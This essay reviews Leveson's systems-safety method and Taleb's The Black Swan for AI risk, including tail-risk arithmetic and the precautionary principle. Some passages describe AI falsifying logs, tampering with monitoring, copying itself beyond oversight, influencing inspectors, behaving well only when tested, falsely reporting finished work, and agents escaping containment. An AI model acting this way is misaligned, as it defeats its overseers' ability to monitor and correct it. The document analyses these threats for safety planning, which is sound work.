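Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who assess AI products for social and ethical risks at six companies (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). Many liked that STPA starts with the people who could lose something and then looks at how a model fits into larger decisions. They were less sure how to use it on a general-purpose model with no fixed application. One research scientist said it was hard even to get people to write down a model of the whole system.

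They also doubted that their companies would adopt it. A product manager thought firms would need to hire "an entirely new type of person" and change what they reward engineers for. These were first impressions, formed after about five minutes of introduction and ten of discussion for each method. The interviews also left too little time for loss scenarios. The interviews are better evidence about company culture than about whether STPA finds hazards in AI.

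*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, which could be another obstacle, and proposes using language models to help. Google's experience suggests that a company can start small, but its engineers were analysing software whose workings they could look up.

Mylius applied STPA to an imagined AI company's internal use of an untrusted agent, and concluded that it can reveal causes that unstructured analysis may miss. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends more such work but leaves open whether STAMP's usefulness will carry over to AI, where developers specify much of a system's behaviour through examples instead of written rules. It also warns that people may mistake a system that has passed a detailed analysis for a safe one.

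### Does it suit AI?

Rohin Shah, who reviewed Leveson's book for the Alignment Newsletter in 2020, thought it would help more with society's handling of AI than with aligning AI systems. A society has governments, companies and teams, and each level can set constraints on the one below. Alignment researchers were mostly studying a single neural network. They had no good language for what its layers do, and no way to put a controller over each one.

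This is less of a limitation now that developers run models in teams. One agent may divide up a job, several others do the parts, and another checks the results, while ordinary software passes messages between them. Engineers can draw that control structure and change it. For example, they can ask what happens if a coding agent wrongly reports that it has finished and the agent in charge has no other way to check.

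Shah's point still holds inside each agent. It also limits what the diagram of a team can show, because agents drawn as separate boxes may be copies of one model with the same flaws. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) tries to extend the method into the network with DeepSTPA, which examines a model's layers and the process of developing it. In a case study on self-driving cars, its developers found it more thorough than ordinary STPA. A large language model would be harder to analyse this way because its functions have no clear boundaries, as one of the people Rismani and colleagues interviewed pointed out.

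Teams of agents can also make the analysis very long. If ten agents can all instruct one another, there are 90 channels (10 × 9), and asking STPA's four questions about just one kind of instruction on each channel makes 360 questions. Developers could reduce that number by limiting which agents may instruct which, and a bad instruction would then also have fewer ways to spread.

A more serious objection is that a very capable AI might not stay within any constraint people set. Leveson's constraints don't require the cooperation of the thing being controlled, but such an AI might tamper with the measurements used to monitor it or try to influence the people who inspect it.

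A former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute takes up this problem in an essay on the forum LessWrong, *Engineering a Safer World: Risk Modelling — and Safety Engineering? — for AI Loss of Control* (2026). The essay accepts that AI can in turn affect every level of the control structure, whether at someone's direction or in pursuit of its own goal. It could falsify the logs a developer relies on, copy itself to places where nobody is monitoring it, or influence the politicians who write the rules. Even obedient AI could weaken control by replacing staff who might have spotted a problem or blown the whistle. The OpenAI agents that escaped containment in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

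The essay argues that this makes the analysis a security problem but doesn't make it useless. Loss of control would probably come through a series of breaches, each making the next easier. Analysts can examine the control structure for ways an AI could interfere with what each controller observes, understands, decides or does. People can also use AI to strengthen the controllers, such as tools that trace which system took an action or assistants that protect their users from manipulation.

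This answers part of the objection. STPA can include an opponent, and looking for weak points at every level is better than trusting a single barrier. But analysts can only list the attacks they think of, and a capable AI could look for the others. AI tools for defence help only if people can trust them. If the analysts can't find a controller that can enforce a constraint, the sensible conclusion is that the developer shouldn't run the system.

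### Which chapters to read

Leveson wrote the book for experienced practitioners, and it goes into more detail than most people working on AI will need. The best place to start is chapters 1 to 4, where she argues against older methods and explains STAMP. Chapter 13, on management and safety culture, is the most useful for anyone who runs an AI team or regulates one. In it, Leveson argues that safety is affordable when engineers design it in from the start, and that quality assurance is the worst department to put in charge of it, because safety then becomes something to check at the end.

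Readers who intend to carry out an STPA will want chapter 8 and the 2018 handbook by Leveson and Thomas, which sets out the four steps used today. Most other readers can skip the long case studies, including a chapter on a friendly-fire accident, but the short chapter 14, on SUBSAFE, is worth reading after chapter 13.

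## What does The Black Swan teach, and how far does it apply to AI?

Leveson's method begins with a list of losses to prevent, but Taleb's *The Black Swan* is about events that nobody would have put on the list. He argues that a few such events have an outsized effect in many areas of life, and that the statistics that experts rely on tend to hide them.

### What counts as a black swan?

Europeans believed that all swans were white until Dutch explorers found black ones in Australia in 1697. In the *Prologue to The Black Swan*, reprinted on the history of mathematics website MacTutor, Taleb defines a black swan as an event with three properties. It is an outlier, because nothing in the past convincingly pointed to it; it has an extreme impact; and after it happens, people come up with explanations that make it seem predictable.

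Taleb's best-known illustration is a turkey. *A Turkey Connects the Wrong Dots and Finds a Black Swan* (Evslin, 2007) quotes the passage in full. Each daily feeding strengthens the turkey's belief that people have its interests at heart, so it feels safest on the Wednesday before Thanksgiving, when it is in most danger. The slaughter surprises the turkey but not the farmer, so whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer.

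Hendrycks defines a black swan more loosely, as a tail event that most people largely could not predict. By this definition, COVID-19 counts as a black swan, even though epidemiologists had warned governments for years. A huge earthquake in California doesn't count, because people there know one will come. Experts expected both, so the only difference is how much attention the public was paying.

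Taleb's own writing suggests that COVID-19 lacks the first mark of a black swan. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) say that Taleb had already guessed in *The Black Swan* that pandemics have heavy tails. They complain that readers misunderstand the book on this point, since an event can have well-known properties and still be impossible to predict. COVID-19 is closer to what Taleb calls a grey swan, an extreme event that people can model, according to *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*, an article from GARP, an association of risk managers.

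Whether a disaster is labelled a black swan affects the remedy. If experts saw it coming, governments need to listen to them, but if nobody did, the only protection is general, such as spare hospital beds.

### Mediocristan and Extremistan

Taleb divides the world into two imaginary countries, Mediocristan and Extremistan. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) uses body weight as an example of Mediocristan. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so one person makes little difference to the weight of a crowd. Wealth belongs to Extremistan, because one person can own more than the poorest two billion put together. Statisticians say that weight has thin tails and wealth has heavy ones.

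Tail events do exist in thin-tailed distributions, contrary to what Hendrycks writes. On a bell curve, about 1 value in 30,000 lies more than four standard deviations above the average. Thin tails only make it very unlikely that a single value will dominate the total. A fairly ordinary extreme can still do enormous harm if it crosses a threshold. For example, one unusually cold morning contributed to the loss of *Challenger*, even though daily temperatures have thin tails.

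The simplest model of Extremistan is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a, for x of at least m

Here X is the harm an accident does, m is the smallest harm that counts, and the exponent a sets how quickly larger accidents become rare. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. If a is above 1, the mean is am/(a − 1), and the worst fraction p of accidents does p^(1 − 1/a) of all the harm. Suppose the smallest accident costs $1 million:

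| | a = 1.5 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Median accident** | $1.6 million | $1.9 million |
| **Mean accident** | $3 million | $11 million |
| **Chance that an accident costs over $100 million** | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 160 |
| **Share of all harm done by the worst 1%** | about 22% | about 66% |

The median hardly changes, so people who have seen only ordinary accidents can't tell which column applies to them. If a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite.

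Estimating the exponent a takes a lot of data, because the standard error is roughly a/√n for n accidents. An estimate of 1.3 from 50 accidents has a 95% range of about 0.9 to 1.7, which includes the exponents in both columns of the table and values below 1, where the mean is infinite. Narrowing the range to between 1.1 and 1.5 takes about 160 accidents. If the Pareto curve fits only the worst 5% of accidents, the analyst needs records of more than 3,000 accidents to get those 160.

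The mean is even harder to learn. For a tail exponent of about 1.13, Taleb and colleagues say it would take 10¹⁴ observations to get an average as reliable as one from 30 observations on a bell curve. They recommend studying the tail instead of forecasting a single number. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) does this with 2,500 years of pandemics and finds an exponent below 1, which would imply an infinite mean. The true mean is finite because deaths can't exceed the world's population, but the average of past pandemics is a poor guide to it.

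Pandemics have heavy tails because they grow by multiplication. An outbreak that grows continuously at 10% a day becomes about 400 times larger in 60 days. At 12% a day it becomes about 1,300 times larger. More generally, suppose that total growth r follows an exponential distribution, which has thin tails, with rate λ. The size of the outbreak is X = e^r, and

P(X > x) = P(r > ln x) = e^(−λ ln x) = x^(−λ)

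This is a Pareto distribution with exponent λ. Mild uncertainty about growth makes the result extremely uncertain, and the same would be true of a computer worm or of AI agents that copy themselves.

### What a clean record proves

If a system fails with probability q on each of n independent trials, the chance that it gets through all of them without failing is (1 − q)^n. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 trials, that chance is about 5%, so 3,000 clean trials still leave a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 3/n, or about 1 in 1,000. A model with that record that answers 10 million requests a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. The record also doesn't show how bad a failure would be.

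Even this bound holds only if conditions stay the same. After 1,000 safe days, the turkey could calculate that its daily risk was at most 0.3%. The arithmetic would be right, but turkeys are killed for Thanksgiving, so the risk isn't the same every day. Releasing a new AI model or giving an old one new tools also changes the conditions, so the earlier record is useful only to the extent that the new system resembles the old one.

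A small error in a probability can also reverse a decision. In a lottery that Hendrycks describes, a play nearly always wins $15, but 0.1% of plays cost the player $10,000, so the expected value is about +$5. If the chance of losing is really 0.3%, the expected value is about −$15.

The bet breaks even when the chance of losing is about 0.15%. A player would need about 2,000 plays without a loss to be 95% confident that the chance is lower than that. If the chance were really 0.3%, 2,000 plays would bring six losses on average, or $60,000, so learning the odds by playing could cost far more than the game is worth.

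### Acting before the evidence arrives

Three pieces of advice follow from this. The first is to plan for extremes instead of averages. Taleb and colleagues give the example of the Netherlands, which builds its dykes for the highest seas possible under its models, even those higher than any on record.

Another lesson is not to wait for evidence of harm before taking precautions. In Mediocristan, waiting usually brings useful information. In Extremistan, most new observations are of ordinary events and reveal little about the worst ones. Many governments put off stockpiling protective equipment before COVID-19, then all tried to buy it at once.

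The last is to demand evidence of safety. Hendrycks, paraphrasing the former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, points out that nobody needs proof that a gun is loaded before refusing to play Russian roulette. For AI, Hendrycks recommends not rushing new systems into large-scale use, giving them only the access their work requires, and asking red teams to imagine how people could misuse the systems. If such measures prevent a disaster, people may decide they were a waste of money because no disaster happened.

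Taleb and colleagues turn this last piece of advice into a rule for public policy. If an action might cause ruin, meaning harm that spreads everywhere and can't be undone, the people who propose it must show that it is safe. Small risks add up when repeated, so a society that takes a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times has a 63% chance of being ruined. Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so no benefit can make up for it.

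### What the critics say

*The American Statistician* devoted several articles to the book in 2007, and MacTutor's *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan* has extracts. Robert Lund called Taleb reckless at times and said professional statisticians would find the book naive throughout, but agreed that extremes often matter more than averages. Aaron Brown, a friend of Taleb's, thought the book contained little new to statisticians and that Taleb was "maybe 20 percent wrong". Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe accused Taleb of judging all statisticians from a small, biased sample, which is the same mistake as concluding that all swans are white. They still recommended the book for its ideas.

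Taleb replied in the same issue that his criticism of statistics applied only to a narrow but important set of problems, and that statistics works very well for things like gambling and measurement errors. That is more careful than the book, which calls the bell curve a "Great Intellectual Fraud". Lindley disliked the book because of its statistics, but the statistician Andrew Gelman liked it for its ideas and stories, which is a sensible way to read it (*Dennis Lindley’s and Christian Robert’s reviews of The Black Swan*, 2009).

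Risk analysts have a more practical complaint about the term "black swan". In *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"*, Paté‐Cornell (2012) says that companies and governments have used it as an excuse to wait for an accident before doing anything. When statistics are scarce, Paté‐Cornell recommends combining all the available evidence into a probability that reflects both chance and ignorance, and watching for near misses and other early signs.

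*Thinking the unthinkable* (Krausmann and Necci, 2021) describes several accidents that fit this complaint. The owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant said that the 2011 tsunami was beyond anything it could have expected. Japan's parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made, and investigators found that the company had neglected records of past natural disasters. The paper also cites a review of 68 chemical industry incidents, which concluded that all of them were predictable and preventable.

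Reviews like that one have the weakness described in Taleb's third mark, because almost anything looks predictable once investigators know what happened. But the records that Fukushima's owner neglected existed before the tsunami, so they aren't a product of hindsight.

A broad definition of "black swan" makes it easier to use the term as an excuse for a failure. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment and management*, counts three kinds of surprise as black swans: events that nobody knew about, events that the risk analysts didn't know about but other people did, and events that people knew about but considered too unlikely to matter. Aven wants risk analysts to take all three more seriously. Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, reply that this definition leads to bad risk management, and would keep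 the term for events that nobody knew about. The narrower definition seems better for AI, because a developer who ignored a published warning shouldn't be able to call the result a black swan.

### What if waiting is dangerous too?

Precaution without probabilities gives little help when delay also causes harm. Suppose that postponing a powerful AI system for a year would lead to 100,000 deaths by slowing medical research. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. Nobody can estimate such a small change reliably, which supports Taleb's criticism of risk estimates. But anyone who chooses between delay and release is still guessing whether the reduction is larger than that.

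Treating ruin as infinitely bad doesn't avoid the problem, because if both releasing the system and delaying it carry some risk of ruin, both are infinitely bad and the rule can't choose between them. Taleb and colleagues argue that uncertainty strengthens the case for caution, just as passengers who doubt the pilot's skill should get off the plane. The argument works for the passengers because the ground is safe, but it is weaker for an AI developer who believes that a more careless rival would go ahead anyway.

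Their best reply is that the rule covers very few cases. Taleb and colleagues say analysts can often tell whether harm could spread across the world by looking at how things are connected, without calculating probabilities. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, but they don't apply the rule to nuclear energy because they consider its harm more limited and better understood. Perrow, however, would abandon nuclear power. Applying the rule therefore depends on deciding which technologies could cause ruin, and people can disagree about that as much as about probabilities.

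Their paper doesn't classify AI. Its rule wouldn't cover a program that reads X-rays in one hospital, since the program's mistakes harm one patient at a time. There is a much stronger case for applying the rule to an AI that could copy itself across the internet and resist removal. Between these extremes, whether the rule applies depends on whether losing control of such systems is a realistic danger, which AI researchers already disagree about.

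### Are AI disasters black swans?

Researchers have written for decades about AI escaping human control, so it would not be a black swan to them. Hendrycks points out that it could still be one for the many people who have never heard of the danger. The success of deep learning, the technique behind today's models, is a better example from AI's past, because many computer science professors had not expected it to transform society for a very long time.

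Hendrycks expects AI risks to be heavy-tailed because AI systems are new, complex and increasingly connected, so one mistake could set off many others. This is plausible, especially for harms that spread by copying, but he infers it from how the systems work rather than from data. There have been too few AI catastrophes to estimate a tail exponent, and some AI harms may have thin tails. An exponent of 1.1 in a model of AI risk is therefore an assumption, and the one that matters most to the result.

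*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk of AI catastrophes without a record of past disasters. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes. A separate team of insurance underwriters then estimates how likely each one is and what it would cost, and the two teams repeat the process. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. One of its scenarios describes a radioactive car bomb exploding in Atlanta and specifies the street corner, the amount of caesium in the bomb and the wind direction.

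In their mathematical model, each round identifies some previously unimagined disasters, and under the model's assumptions this gives better estimates than history alone. History alone is a weak standard of comparison for AI, since an estimate based only on past catastrophes would put the risk of an unprecedented one at zero. The model can't show that underwriters would get the probabilities right. Still, writing out a scenario in detail can reveal that it is less plausible than it seemed, so the method could correct exaggerated fears as well as complacency.

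*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) argues that black swans can occur even in an unchanging world, because people treat a rare outcome as impossible and misjudge how bad it would be. The paper proves that these misperceptions don't change which choice looks best in problems with only one step or two possible states. With three states and two steps, they can make a bad plan look like the best one.

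They illustrate this with Lehman Brothers, a bank that collapsed within 72 hours in 2008 when, they say, only investors' view of it had changed. The example is debatable, because investors also change a bank's real condition when they pull their money out. The theorems show that mistaken beliefs can cause disasters in a stable world, but not how often this will happen with AI. Watching for changes in a model's surroundings won't help developers catch a danger they wrongly ruled out from the start.

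### Can AI safety be antifragile?

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, want AI safety to improve under shocks, like the things Taleb describes in *Antifragile*. They criticise developers for testing a model once against a fixed set of dangers, when attackers often find ways around new safeguards within days. They propose continuing to expose models to rare and difficult situations after release, and using each failure to make the next version safer.

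Jin and Lee also say that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems, but their mathematics shows only that someone could hold beliefs that lead to catastrophe in any setting with at least three states and two steps, not that developers will hold them. Their practical advice is sound even without the claim of inevitability.

A system can benefit from failures only if it survives them, and this limit on antifragility matters more for AI than for most technologies. Air travel can become safer after a crash because investigators can find the cause and other airlines can act on it. If an AI disaster killed everyone, or left people permanently unable to regain control, nobody could use the lesson. Taleb makes the same point in his work on ruin: a gambler who has lost everything can't use what he learned in another round.

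Jin and Lee avoid this problem by keeping the failures small, in simulations or limited trials that people can recover from. This works well for failures that developers can stage safely, but it is much weaker against an AI that behaves well whenever it detects a test, because the first informative failure might happen in the real world.

### Which parts to read

*The Black Swan* is the easiest of the three books to read and to abridge. The prologue gives the definition, chapter 3 introduces Mediocristan and Extremistan, and chapter 4 tells the story of the turkey. Chapter 8, on failures missing from the historical record, is useful for anyone who judges safety from past successes. Chapter 15 criticizes the bell curve and is best read alongside the statisticians' reviews. Most of the rest is anecdote and argument with economists.

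Readers short of time can start with Taleb's free essay *The Fourth Quadrant*, which covers where statistics works and where it doesn't. Those mainly interested in disasters humanity could not recover from will get more from the 2014 paper on precaution than from *Antifragile*.
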